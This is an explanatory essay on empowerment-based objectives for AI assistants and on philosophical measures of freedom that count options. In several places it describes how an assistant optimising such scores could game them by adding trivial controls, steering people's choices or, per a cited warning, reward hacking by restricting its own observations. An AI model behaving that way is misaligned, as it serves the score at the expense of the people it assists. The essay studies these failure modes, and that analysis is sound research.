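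These results favour a list that the person can revise over one that nobody can. According to the paper, they hold only if the robot does not hinder the person's ability to make revisions. An assistant that maximizes empowerment has an incentive to influence every revision, because a new variable can only raise the score, and one that is easy to control raises it with the least effort. The person would probably also ask this assistant what to add.

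## What trained systems do under such objectives

An assistant in a real house could rarely calculate channel capacity exactly. The standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, requires the probability of every outcome for every sequence of actions, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. In Lunar Lander, the game in which Du and colleagues tested their assistant, the pilot has six possible actions, so ten steps allow about 60 million sequences, and a game can last 1,000 steps. Researchers therefore train assistants on quantities that are easier to estimate, and the choice of quantity affects which kinds of control an assistant can easily add.

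### The spread of final states

For their study with human pilots, Du and colleagues replaced capacity with variance. From each state, their program simulated ten runs of random actions and measured how widely the lander's final positions varied. The copilot's reward was

R = R_task + c × Var(S_f)

where S_f is the final state and c sets the weight of the bonus.

Variance depends on the units. Suppose random actions leave an occupant at either end of a 10-metre hall equally often, and leave a lamp on or off equally often. Each choice provides 1 bit of capacity. In metres, the occupant's position has a variance of 25. The lamp's brightness has a variance of 0.25 if the model records it as 0 or 1, but 2,500 if the model records it as 0 or 100 percent. If the assistant adds the variances, the lamp counts for a hundredth as much as the hall in the first case and a hundred times as much in the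 second.

Variance is also higher for extreme outcomes than for a wide choice of outcomes. If random actions are equally likely to leave the occupant anywhere along the hall, the variance is about 8.3, a third of what it is when the occupant can end up only at the two ends. An assistant could therefore raise the score by closing off the middle of the hall.

Du and colleagues' substitute also loses the protection against static, because a lamp that flickers by itself adds variance. They acknowledge that the substitute assumes noise is small and equal everywhere, and that it is sensitive to noise that differs between states.

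None of this mattered much in Lunar Lander, where the bonus counted only the craft's position. Twenty participants each played 50 games with a copilot that received the bonus and 50 with one that did not. They landed successfully in 33 percent of games with the bonus and 17 percent without it. Their comments suggested that the copilot with the bonus steadied the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters. Losing some immediate control helped them land, as long as the bonus was too small to keep the craft hovering.

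### Counting reachable states

Franzmeyer and colleagues rewarded their altruistic agents for the diversity of states that another agent could reach. In a world without chance, the simplest such measure is a count:

N(s) = number of different states the other agent can reach from s in n steps

The logarithm of this count is the older, final-state version of empowerment, so lamps and useful options are worth the same as before. Without the logarithm, devices that work at the same time become even more attractive, since twenty lamps multiply the count by about a million. An assistant that maximized the expected count would prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving someone those lamps, worth about 1,050 states on average, to giving them 1,000 useful destinations for certain.

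### Learning how much an action matters

Myers and colleagues measured the influence of what the human actually does:

E = 𝔼[ Σ γᵗ I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ]

Here aₜ is the human's action at time t, s⁺ is a state at a randomly chosen later time, and γ is a discount factor. Unlike capacity, the formula does not maximise over ways of choosing actions.

To estimate the influence, the program trains neural networks to pick out the state that really followed from a set of unrelated states. One network, φ, receives the human's action, and another, φ′, does not. A third, ψ, represents the later state. The assistant's reward is

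r = (φ(s, a_robot, a_human) − φ′(s, a_robot))ᵀ ψ(s⁺)

Apart from a constant, this approximates the logarithm of how many times more likely the later state becomes once we know the human's action. If pressing a switch raises the probability that a lamp is on from 1/2 to 1, the press contributes 1 bit.

This dependence on behaviour gives some protection against trivial channels, because a device that nobody uses adds nothing to the score. In the toggle board example, a person who wants to enter a room keeps trying a door and ignores the switches. Over a one-step horizon, the switch interface scores 0 bits and the room interface scores 2 bits, so an assistant with this objective would open the doors. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues say their result applies to this line of work, but their proof concerns capacity.

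The protection disappears if the person starts playing with the board. At every step they can flip one of seven switches or wait, and a random choice among those eight options carries 3 bits, whereas choosing a room carries 2 bits once. An assistant that could draw people into idle switch-flipping might therefore earn more reward than one that opened the doors.

Myers and colleagues first tested their method in Du and colleagues' grid of movable blocks. With two blocks, it eventually earned rewards similar to those of an assistant trained on the spread of final states. With five or more, that assistant did worse than one that acted at random, while the new method continued to help. They then used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare meals together, with a program trained to imitate human play taking the human's part.

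| Kitchen | Learned influence | Spread of final states | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

In one recorded game, the assistant waited for the human to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another. It left a nearly full pot alone because following the human's lead gave the human's action more effect, although this is not always the quickest way to finish a meal.

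The method requires observing the human's actions, and the experiments included no real people. Myers and colleagues also warn that an assistant able to restrict the information in its own observations could reward hack, meaning it earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended. They add that empowerment can conflict with what people want. For example, having a child leaves a family with fewer places to go on holiday, but an assistant should not try to prevent the family from having one.

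### Language models that stop at a choice

Ellis and colleagues turned empowerment into a rule for when a coding assistant should stop writing. They took existing programs, cut each at a random point, and used a language model to estimate the probability of the code that followed. The assistant then learned to write the longest continuation that satisfied

−log₂ P(next i tokens | program so far) < η

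A token is a word or part of a word. In the simulated tests, the threshold η was 0.32, so a continuation needed a probability above about 0.80 for the assistant to write it. If the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95, their combined probability is 0.92 and the assistant learns to write them. A fourth token with a probability of 0.5 would reduce the combined probability to 0.46, so the assistant learns to leave that token to the programmer.

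The connection with empowerment is an upper bound. The programmer's next token can't influence later text by more bits than there is uncertainty about the token:

I(next token ; later text) ≤ H(next token)

Typing a predictable token therefore gives a person little influence, so they lose little if the assistant types it for them. But an unpredictable token isn't always important. Whether a variable is named "total" or "amount" may be hard to predict and may affect many later lines, so the rule can treat this like a choice between two algorithms, even though the program works the same way with either name.

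The rule gives the assistant little opportunity to create trivial choices. The assistant learns to reproduce parts of existing programs, so it cannot raise a score by filling the programmer's screen with new decisions.

In simulated tests, a language model played the programmer on 554 competition problems. The empowerment assistants raised its success rate by an average of 192 percent over a baseline trained without the stopping rule. A study with 18 people compared an empowerment assistant with an untrained assistant limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. The empowerment assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1 percent of its suggestions, compared with 6.2 percent for the untrained assistant, and later deleted less of what they had accepted.

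Some of that advantage may have come from interrupting less. The simulated tests partly address this, because the new assistant also solved more problems than versions limited to 10 tokens. All the tests used competition problems, and Ellis and colleagues say an assistant for ordinary software may need a better estimate of what is predictable.

A related method measures the influence of language models themselves. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, averaged the same kind of mutual information over the states that an agent visits:

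E = 𝔼[ I(aₜ ; s* | sₜ) ]

where s* is a later state. They estimated it from text with networks like those of Myers and colleagues:

Ê = 𝔼[ φ(o, a)ᵀψ(o*) − φ(o)ᵀψ(o*) ]

Here o and o* are written descriptions of the current and later states. The networks learn to represent "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" similarly, whereas a simple count would treat them as different outcomes. In small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with directly calculated values. Song and colleagues caution that the estimate can be biased when training uses a limited number of comparison examples.

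The networks remove differences in wording, but not trivial differences in the world. In the grid experiments, the agent had to reach a particular square, and no goal required a particular arrangement of boxes. Yet its empowerment was higher when it was surrounded by movable boxes than when it had an open route between fixed ones, because pushing boxes gave it more options. However, Song and colleagues found that empowerment correlated strongly with average task performance across the text-based games, websites and software tools they tested. Empowerment was therefore a useful indicator of ability when the agents were not trained to increase it.

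### No reported case among these assistants

In these experiments, Du, Myers, Ellis and their colleagues report no assistant that gave people trivial controls in place of useful ones. This is only weak evidence that assistants would avoid doing so, because the ones tested could move blocks, pass ingredients, fire thrusters or suggest code, but could not install gadgets. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculated the scores in the toggle board example but did not train an assistant there. Yang and colleagues measured harm to bystanders, which is a different failure.

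Agents trained to increase their own influence provide more direct evidence, because some of them had only trivial things to control.

### An agent that learned to change digits

Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016), in *Variational Intrinsic Control*, trained agents to find as many distinguishable things to do as possible. An agent chooses an option Ω, which is a way of behaving until some stopping point, and ends in a state s_f. The objective is

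I(Ω ; s_f | s₀) = H(Ω | s₀) − H(Ω | s₀, s_f)

where s₀ is the starting state. A second network, q, tries to infer the option from the final state. The agent's reward is

r = log q(Ω | s₀, s_f) − log p(Ω | s₀)

Empowerment is high when the agent has many options and each has recognizable results. Most of the experiments used a variant that infers the individual actions.

In one of these, the environment was a picture of two handwritten digits. The agent could raise or lower either digit by one, with 9 wrapping round to 0, or leave both alone. After each action, the program picked a random handwritten example of each digit, so the agent could control which digits appeared but not the handwriting. With ten actions it could reach any of the 100 pairs, because each digit was at most five steps from its target.

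The trained agent reached an empowerment of 4.6 nats (6.64 bits), equivalent to about 99.5 distinguishable states out of 100. A remote control with 100 worthless channels has the same score. The agent had learned almost complete control of a display of digits that served no purpose, without anyone telling it what a digit was. But it had nothing useful to control instead, so the experiment does not show that it would have chosen the digits over something useful.

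In another experiment, an agent on a grid of 36 cells with three blocks to push first learned to reach different places and later learned to move the blocks. Its empowerment rose to 7.1 nats, equivalent to about 1,200 states. Position alone could have provided at most 36 states, or 3.6 nats, so about half the score came from rearranging blocks that nobody needed moved.

Gregor and colleagues also showed how a poor estimate of empowerment can undervalue freedom. One of their grids contained a corridor and an open square where a wrong move sent the agent to a trap and moves sometimes failed at random. An agent could cross the square safely if it tracked its position as it went, but it soon fell into the trap if it chose its moves in advance. Measuring empowerment over fixed sequences of actions therefore made the corridor score higher than the square. An assistant that scored a person this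 way would have a reason to keep them in the corridor.

### Different poses and distant places

Later methods of skill discovery, in which an agent learns a set of behaviours before it has a task, kept much of this design. DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", was an influential example from 2018. It uses a fixed set of skills and rewards the agent when a network can identify the current skill z from the state:

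r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

With 30 equally likely skills, the reward is at most log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. A legged robot can reach that limit by holding 30 slightly different poses, if the network can tell them apart, and it would get no more reward for walking to 30 distant places.

Training can also discourage the robot from leaving familiar poses. Gregor and colleagues found this problem in their own method. When the agent reaches a new place, the inference network has not yet learned to recognize skills there, so it predicts them badly and the reward is low. The agent then turns back before it can discover anything better.

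Park, Rybkin and Levine addressed this in 2024 with a method called METRA. They had concluded, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recount, that mutual information does not match a useful spread of behaviour. METRA learns a map φ of the environment and rewards progress across it in the direction assigned to a skill:

r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz, where neighbouring states are at most 1 unit apart on the map

Under METRA, thirty poses a few movements apart earn little reward, whereas a long walk earns a lot. Bastankhah and colleagues report that later work showed METRA's objective to be equivalent to one based on mutual information. The improvement may therefore come more from how METRA measures differences than from abandoning mutual information.

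The number of steps between two states reflects effort better than it reflects value. With one switch flipped per step, turning on a board of 100 switches takes 100 steps. A map that measures distance in steps could therefore place the "all off" and "all on" states far apart, while entering the room that a person wants might take only one step.

In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine examined what skills of this kind can guarantee. They described each policy by how much time it spends in each state. The possible descriptions form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and for any reward that depends on the state, at least one corner is optimal. Maximizing mutual information selects corners, but not necessarily all of them, because there can be more corners than states, and a channel can always reach its capacity with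 no more inputs (here, skills) than outputs (here, states).

The learned skills provably do not include an optimal policy for every reward. However, under an assumed procedure for adapting to a new task, their average behaviour is the starting point that provably minimizes the worst-case loss. This guarantee also treats a reward for lighting a lamp the same as a reward for reaching a doctor.

In *Information Prioritization through Empowerment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022), Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues took a similar approach to images, treating features that an agent could control as "functionally relevant". They trained simulated robots with distracting videos in the background, including other robots that the agent could not move. Their method earned up to 20 percent more reward than earlier ones. Control was a good guide to relevance there because every task involved moving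 the robot.

Bastankhah and colleagues found a similar result in 2026 when they used METRA in experiments with random distractors. In all three environments, agents that learned tasks from METRA's description of the world earned more reward than agents that used the raw, noisy observations. These tasks also depended on things the agent could control.

### Keys that do the wrong thing

An assistant can also leave the amount of control unchanged but connect it to the wrong results. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, studied interfaces that translate a person's commands, such as key presses or eye movements, into actions. A simple objective is the information that a command x carries about the next state s′, given the current state s:

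I(x ; s′ | s)

On a keyboard with 26 letter keys, each pressed equally often, the empowerment score is log₂ 26, or 4.70 bits. If someone rearranges the letters at random, each key still produces a different letter, so the score stays the same. But the typist may no longer be able to write a sentence.

Reddy and colleagues assumed that confusing interfaces make people's commands noisier. They therefore added a term for how well the current state predicts the command:

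I(s ; x) + I(x ; s′ | s) = I(x ; (s, s′))

This score was tested on data from five earlier experiments, totaling more than 540,000 time steps. It predicted how well people did with an interface in four of the five, and the average rank correlation was 0.43.

Reddy and colleagues' analysis of Lunar Lander data initially gave the opposite result. A helpful assistant ignored many commands to prevent crashes, which reduced the pilot's influence over the next moment but increased the pilot's influence over how the game ended. When they measured information about the final state instead, the correlation became positive. They call the need to choose the time gap between a command and the state being measured the main limit on the method's generality.

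They also used the score to train an interface. Twelve people moved a cursor with a mouse whose direction the program had rotated by an unknown angle. The program adjusted the angle to raise the score. It usually settled near no rotation or near 180 degrees, which reverses every movement. People could learn to steer with either, and one participant said angles near 90 or 270 degrees were harder. The score therefore favoured interfaces that people could understand, including ones that reversed their movements.

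The added term can also reward useless activity. Suppose a panel lights one of 64 buttons at random and a person presses the lit button. The state predicts each press perfectly, so I(s ; x) is 6 bits, even if the presses do nothing. A menu that reliably delivers 64 different services also scores 6 bits if the person uses them equally often for reasons the interface cannot observe.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a general version of the rearranged keyboard example in November 2026. Their smallest example has two equally likely goals. A working interface delivers the intended result 90 percent of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals. An observer can identify the goal from a delivered result but learns nothing about it from a failure, so the observer learns 0.9 bits on average.

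Now suppose someone swaps the two results and the person keeps using the controls as before. The observer knows about the swap and can still identify the goal 90 percent of the time, again learning 0.9 bits. But the person's success rate falls from 90 percent to zero. If the person has only these two actions, empowerment is also 0.9 bits both before and after the swap.

The same thing happens with more goals if the interface delivers a wrong result for every goal. A score that ignores which result belongs to which goal therefore cannot guarantee any success. The proof requires that, before the swap, pursuing one goal never achieves another by accident.

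It also assumes that people do not adapt. Someone who notices the swap can press the other button and recover the 90 percent success rate, much as Reddy and colleagues' participants learned to steer a reversed mouse. Adapting is harder with a whole keyboard, or if the interface changes again before the person has learned it. Reddy and colleagues' remedy helps only if the confusion makes commands noisier, so it would not help someone who presses the same wrong button each time.

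This indifference to labels can help an agent that pursues its own influence. Bastankhah and colleagues describe a game in which one button makes a character jump and another makes it crouch. They proved that if the buttons are swapped in some states, an agent with the best possible skills presses whichever button produces the jump. Its learned description of what it can do from each state is the same with either arrangement. An assistant that judged a person's controls by such a description would rate both arrangements the same, even if the person had learned only one of them.

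## The older debate over measuring freedom by counting options

Philosophers and economists met the same problem when they tried to compare how free different people or countries are. The obvious method was to count the things people are free to do, but this treats every act alike.

Charles Taylor (1979), in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty*, attacked counting options as a measure of freedom by comparing Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but probably had far fewer traffic lights per head. Only some Londoners worshipped in public, mostly once a week, while nearly all had to stop at red lights every day. Someone who stops at five lights a day stops 1,825 times a year, whereas a ban on weekly services blocks 52 acts. Anyone who only counted restricted acts could therefore conclude that Albania was the freer country.

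Taylor thought this conclusion absurd. He argued that freedom matters because we have purposes, and some purposes matter more than others. A red light barely interferes with any of them, while a ban on religion blocks something many people build their lives around. On this view, nobody can say how free a person is without judging the importance of what they are free to do.

### Three axioms that lead to counting

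Counting is harder to give up than Taylor's example suggests. In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) derived the counting rule from three assumptions that each look reasonable. They compared menus, which are sets of options from which a person can choose exactly one. A ≽ B means that menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B, A ≻ B means that it offers more, and A ∼ B means that the two offer the same amount.

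Their first axiom is that someone with only one option has no freedom of choice, whatever the option is:

{x} ∼ {y}

The second is that two different options offer more freedom than one:

{x, y} ≻ {x}

The third, called strong independence, is that adding the same new option x to two menus does not change how they compare:

A ≽ B if and only if A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}

Suppose the options are ways of getting to work. By the first axiom, {train} ∼ {bus}. Adding a bicycle to both gives {train, bicycle} ∼ {bus, bicycle}. The first axiom also gives {bicycle} ∼ {taxi}, and adding the bus to both gives {bus, bicycle} ∼ {bus, taxi}. If the ranking is transitive, {train, bicycle} ∼ {bus, taxi}, although these menus share no options. Repeating the argument shows that all menus of the same size tie.

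Larger menus also have to win. By the second axiom, {train, bus} ≻ {train}, and adding a bicycle to both sides gives {train, bus, bicycle} ≻ {train, bicycle}. Since menus of equal size tie, any three options beat any two. The only transitive ranking that satisfies all three axioms is therefore

A ≽ B if and only if |A| ≥ |B|

where |A| is the number of options in A.

Empowerment in a world without chance is the logarithm of the number of outcomes an agent can bring about, so it ranks menus of outcomes by how many they contain. But the axioms determine only the order of the menus, and the number of options, its square and its logarithm all give the same order. The theorem therefore gives no reason to treat a gain from 1 bit to 2 as equal to a gain from 9 to 10. In *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, Cote (2021) similarly criticizes philosophers who read too much into the size of their freedom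 scores.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves thought the counting rule naive. Cote explains that they presented the theorem as a kind of impossibility result, in which anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable must reject at least one of the axioms.

### The person's own preferences

The economist Amartya Sen rejected the first axiom. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, quotes an example in which Sen wants to walk home from the office. In one case he may only walk, and in the other he may only hop on one leg. Each menu has one option, but Sen finds it absurd to call them equal in "effective freedom". The second axiom fails for a similar reason, since permission to hop adds nothing for someone who can already walk. Sen also said that people with interesting lives ahead of them gain no freedom from the option of being beheaded at dawn.

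If a measure of control followed Sen, the value of a lamp would depend on whether the person wanted it. This would keep most gadgets from inflating the score, but the score would then depend on wants that confinement may have produced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003) gives the old example of the contented slave, who can do everything they desire because they have stopped desiring anything they can't do.

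Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, shows how this happens in a formal ranking. Bob can become a doctor or a farmer and would rather be a doctor. A new government then closes the medical schools, and Bob comes to prefer farming. Costella uses a rule from Puppe and Xu, which here pools the options from Bob's old and new menus, finds his favourites among them, and counts how many each menu contains. While Bob still wants to be a doctor, the old menu contains one favourite and the new one none. Once he prefers farming, both contain one, so by this ranking he has lost no freedom. Under such a rule, someone could raise people's scores by persuading them to prefer the options they still have.

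Costella nevertheless defends using people's own preferences to judge whether an option helps them express what they care about. Expressing this depends on having alternatives to reject. Being able to turn down medicine is part of what makes farming Bob's own choice. Costella assumes that an option adds to this value only if it differs meaningfully from the existing options, so the account still needs a way to judge similarity.

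### What a reasonable person might want

Jones and Sugden suggested in 1982 that we judge someone's options by the preferences a reasonable person might have in their position, rather than by what they actually want. An option is significant if at least one reasonable person would strictly prefer it to everything else on the menu. Adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise leaves freedom unchanged. A rotten apple therefore adds no freedom to a menu that already contains a good one. Closing the medical schools still reduces Bob's freedom after his change of mind, because a reasonable person could want to be a doctor.

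Jones and Sugden also proved that these two principles conflict with the axiom that all single options are equal. Suppose every reasonable person prefers walking to hopping. Then:

{walk, hop} ≻ {hop}, because walking is significant
{hop} ∼ {walk}, because neither menu offers a choice
{walk} ∼ {walk, hop}, because hopping is insignificant

Channel capacity gives every single option a score of zero, so it treats being able only to walk and being able only to hop as equal. Any measure that treats single options as equal, and gives someone who can only hop credit for gaining the ability to walk, must also give someone who can only walk credit for gaining permission to hop. Otherwise {walk, hop} would have to score higher than itself. If a designer wants worthless options to add nothing, the score has to depend on what a person's situation is like even when they have no choice.

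Deciding who counts as reasonable is harder. Costella reviews attempts to define reasonable preferences by their content, such as the preferences of a person's social group or those a person might hold in future, and notes that none has won general agreement. Constanze Binder instead derives them from the person's own deeper values and identities. This avoids imposing an outsider's view of a good life, but people must know how each option ranks under each of their values, and someone else must find this out. The designer of a measure of control must therefore either specify the values to use or rely on people's own values, which are very hard to observe.

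### Counting differences instead of options

Strong independence has implausible results even when everyone agrees that the options are useful. By the first axiom, {train} ∼ {blue bus}. If we add a red bus to both menus, strong independence implies that {train, red bus} ∼ {blue bus, red bus}. Most people would say that the train and the bus offer a real choice and the two buses hardly any. The red bus adds more freedom to the menu with the train than to the menu with the blue bus, so its contribution must depend on what is already on the menu.

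Economists who study the preservation of species have developed measures with this property. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, builds up the diversity of a set from the distances between its members:

V(S) = max over x in S of [V(S without x) + d(x, S without x)]

Here d is the distance from x to the most similar member that remains. A near-duplicate has a close neighbour, so it adds little.

Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, use attributes instead. Each attribute has a value, and the diversity of a set is the sum of the values of all attributes that at least one member has:

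V(S) = Σ λₐ, over every attribute a found in S

where λₐ is the value of attribute a. A second bus adds only the attributes that the first one lacks. Sher (2015), in *Evaluating Allocations of Freedom*, extends this approach to people's freedom, including cases where they can choose only between uncertain outcomes.

The main objection is that someone has to supply the distances or the attribute values. Two buses that differ only in colour are nearly identical to a commuter, but not to a photographer, or to a passenger whose religion allows them to board only the blue one. METRA measures distance in steps, so nobody has to supply it, but steps reflect effort rather than how much the difference matters to a person.

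Cote offers a way to judge similarity without ranking the options as better or worse. Two options could count as more different when a given person is more likely to prefer one to the other, or would probably have a stronger preference between them. Most people don't mind which colour of bus they take, so buses that differ only in colour would count as similar. This is more neutral than a list of good options, but it still relies on people's values, and it may give little weight to differences that matter a great deal to a minority and that others ignore.

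Even if people agree on the distances between options, they still have to decide how to combine them. Cote reports several proofs by Martin van Hees that conditions that seem natural for a ranking based on diversity cannot all be met at once.

### A bus, a train and ten buses

Suppose one town has a blue bus and a train, and another has ten buses that differ only in colour, including a blue one. All go to the same place. We set the distance between a bus and a train at 1, the distance between any two buses of different colours at 0.01, and the diversity of a single option at zero. For Nehring and Puppe's measure, we value the attributes of travelling by road and travelling by rail at 1 each, and each bus colour at 0.01.

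| Rule | Bus and train | Ten buses | More freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 2 options (1 bit) | 10 options (3.32 bits) | Ten buses |
| Weitzman's diversity | 1.00 | 0.09 | Bus and train |
| Nehring and Puppe's diversity | 2.01 | 1.10 | Bus and train |
| Own favourites, for someone who prefers trains | 1 | 0 | Bus and train |
| Own favourites, for someone who prefers buses | 1 | 10 | Ten buses |
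| Reasonable preferences, colour never matters | More than one bus | Same as one bus | Bus and train |

The person who prefers buses doesn't care about colour, so all ten buses tie as favourites, and Puppe and Xu's rule counts each of them. Taking preferences into account removes options the person dislikes, but not duplicates of an option they like. If the rule compared only the best option on each menu, the towns would tie, but the train would then be worth nothing to this person, even as a backup.

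The reasonable-preference result depends on which preferences count as reasonable. If a reasonable person could have a favourite colour, every extra bus is significant and adds freedom. Jones and Sugden's principles then no longer determine which town is freer.

Both diversity measures rank the bus and the train above the coloured buses only when there are few colours. Painting buses costs less than building a railway, and with 102 colours the second town scores higher under both measures, reaching 1.01 on Weitzman's and 2.02 on Nehring and Puppe's.

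### Measuring freedom without judging it

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that people have more or less freedom overall, and that we can measure it. Carter wants the measure not to depend on how valuable the options are. Cote recounts his example of a released prisoner, who can be joyful without having any particular activity in mind. Our aims also change, so we have reason to want freedom before we know what we will do with it.

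Carter also challenges Taylor and Sen with an argument adapted from Will Kymlicka. If a freedom counts only because it is important, its importance already gives us a reason to protect it. We can then protect worship, speech and medical care directly, and measuring overall freedom adds nothing. Cote replies that this argument works against measures that give more weight to better options, but not against those that give more weight to dissimilar ones.

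Carter starts from a formula by Hillel Steiner:

freedom = F / (F + U)

where F is the number of acts a person can perform without being stopped and U is the number that others prevent. Channel capacity has nothing that corresponds to U. It treats a person who cannot walk 100 metres because of a disability the same as a person who cannot do so because others attack them, whereas Kramer thinks the attacks deserve special weight. Kramer's version of the formula squares F, on the grounds that what people can do should matter more than what others stop them from doing.

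To use any such formula, we have to know what counts as one act. A driver who signals a turn by extending an arm through the window has done two things on one philosophical theory, and one thing described in two ways on another. If every description counts, the number of acts may be infinite. Carter treats the signal as one act, a bodily movement, and weights it by how much space and time its foreseeable effects take up. If you can start an avalanche by clapping and I can't, your clap counts for more than mine. To keep the number of acts finite, Carter divides space and time into small units, so we have to choose a resolution for the measure, as we do for empowerment.

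When different acts share some effects, Carter counts those effects only once. So a choice of 21 detergents offers little more freedom than a choice of seven, since they all wash the same clothes. Similarly, ten buses on the same road add little, while a train on its own line adds more.

Physical overlap is a poor guide to how similar options are. Trips to two pizzerias at opposite ends of a city overlap less than trips to a Thai and a Korean restaurant next door to each other, yet the pizzerias offer less variety. Conversely, someone at a computer can play chess, watch a film or mark essays with almost the same movements in the same chair. If freedom is measured by physical extent, a switch that floodlights an empty valley could also count for more than one that unlocks a front door.

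### What Carter and Kramer can say to Taylor

Carter and Kramer reject Taylor's arithmetic because they count combinations of acts instead of single acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies this to laws. A law rarely makes an act physically impossible, but the punishment prevents people from combining that act with others. Someone who drives through a red light and pays a fine can't spend that money on anything else. Someone imprisoned for worshipping can't combine worship with a job, a journey or dinner at home.

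Suppose a person can do or skip each of ten activities, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If worship leads to prison and rules out the other nine, 512 combinations without worship remain, and only one with it. The ban has removed 511 combinations, nearly half the total. A small fine for worship that rules out only one of the other activities removes 256. A state that bans religion also has to watch and punish people, which probably removes many options besides worship. By this count, Britain could easily have been freer than Albania, and reaching that result requires no judgment about the value of religion.

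But if the state imposed the same prison sentence for whistling, that ban would also remove 511 combinations. Carter can accept this because he treats the special importance of worship as separate from how much freedom a person has overall. Kramer, in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), allows the importance of particular freedoms to affect the overall measure, so a ban on worship can reduce overall freedom more than a ban on whistling. *Overall Freedom Measurement and Evaluation* (2019) defends a partly evaluative approach of this kind. This approach answers Taylor more naturally, but it requires someone to decide how much weight each freedom gets.

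Without such weights, trivial acts can inflate the total. A person with three free acts and one prevented act scores 0.75 on Steiner's formula. If others then prevent two of the free acts and the person gains 96 trivial ones, leaving 97 free acts and three prevented ones, the score rises to 0.97. Carter's weighting by physical extent would reduce this effect if the new acts had small or overlapping consequences, but it would not discount them for being trivial.

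### Worth nothing or worth a little

A measure of control has to assign some value to an option that seems trivial. Itai Sher's *Neutral freedom and freedom as control* (2021) analyses judges who value flexibility and are neutral between outcomes in advance. It models imperfect control by treating each choice as a lottery over outcomes, which is also how a noisy channel represents an action. Such a judge has no reason to favour the doctor over the lamp before learning what the person wants, although we usually know that people are more likely to need a doctor.

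If trivial options count for even a little, enough of them can outweigh an important one, as the 102 buses outweighed the train. Giving them no weight prevents this, but it requires being sure that the person will never want them. Carter's point about changing aims is a good reason to doubt that anyone could be sure of this.

A measure can also limit how much a whole category contributes. If Nehring and Puppe's list contains only ten colours, worth 0.01 each, colour can add at most 0.10, however many buses the town buys. The limit holds only if nobody can add colours to the list, and setting it requires a judgement about how much colour matters in the person's life. A limit that is generous for a commuter would be far too low for a painter choosing among ten tubes of paint.

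## Counting attainable goals instead of distinguishable states

Heitzig and Potham propose replacing channel capacity with a measure called individual power. It requires a list of goals that a person might have, whereas capping what each category can contribute requires a judgement about every category. The assistant estimates how likely the person would be to reach each goal if they pursued it, then combines the estimates into a score in bits. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) sets out the measure and a way to train robots on it. Their 2026 paper derives the formula from axioms.

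### From goals to bits

A goal is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. The goal "See a doctor" contains every state in which the occupant is with a doctor, regardless of which lamps are on. The assistant does not try to guess which goal in the goal family the person has. The 2026 paper adds a condition called coverage, which requires every possible state to belong to at least one goal.

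For each goal g, the assistant calculates the person's goal-attainment capability C from the current state s:

- C(s, g) = 1 if s already satisfies g
- C(s, g) = 0 if the process has ended without reaching g
- C(s, g) = γ × the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′, in all other cases

Here γ is a discount factor just below 1, and the average assumes that the person is trying to reach g. Suppose a bus takes three steps to reach the doctor and runs nine days in ten, and the person has no other way to get there. If γ is 0.95, the capability is 0.9 × 0.95³ ≈ 0.77.

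Individual power adds up the capabilities after raising each to a power:

I = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, which favours goals the person can reach reliably. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, someone certain to reach whichever of two goals they choose scores log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone with an even chance of reaching whichever of four goals they choose scores log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits. If ζ were 1, both would score 1 bit.

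Individual power avoids two errors of channel capacity. A patient who doesn't know which of ten medicines works has a capability of 0.1 for recovering. A doctor's advice raises that capability to 1 but may not raise channel capacity. Individual power also falls when someone swaps the buttons on an interface, which leaves capacity unchanged. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, an interface delivers whichever of two results the person chooses 90 percent of the time, so the person's power is log₂ (2 × 0.81) ≈ 0.70 bits. After someone swaps the results, both capabilities are zero and the score is minus infinity, the logarithm of zero.

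### What the axioms require

Heitzig and Potham list seven properties that a measure of power should have and prove that only this formula has them all, apart from the choice of ζ and the unit. Each property settles part of the formula:

| Property | What it settles |
|---|---|
| Only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to, and goals that are equally attainable in two situations don't affect how the two compare | The score depends on a sum with one term per goal |
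| Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | A capability of zero contributes zero |
| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises power | The terms grow faster than the capabilities |
| Discounting all goals equally doesn't change which situation has more power | Each term is a power, C^ζ |
| The power in two independent parts of life adds up | The score is the logarithm of the sum |

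The first row includes the axiom of neutrality between goals, so a person who can reach k goals with certainty scores log₂ k, whatever those goals are. This is the counting rule that Pattanaik and Xu derived for menus, applied to a list of goals. Trivial goals on the list count as much as any others.

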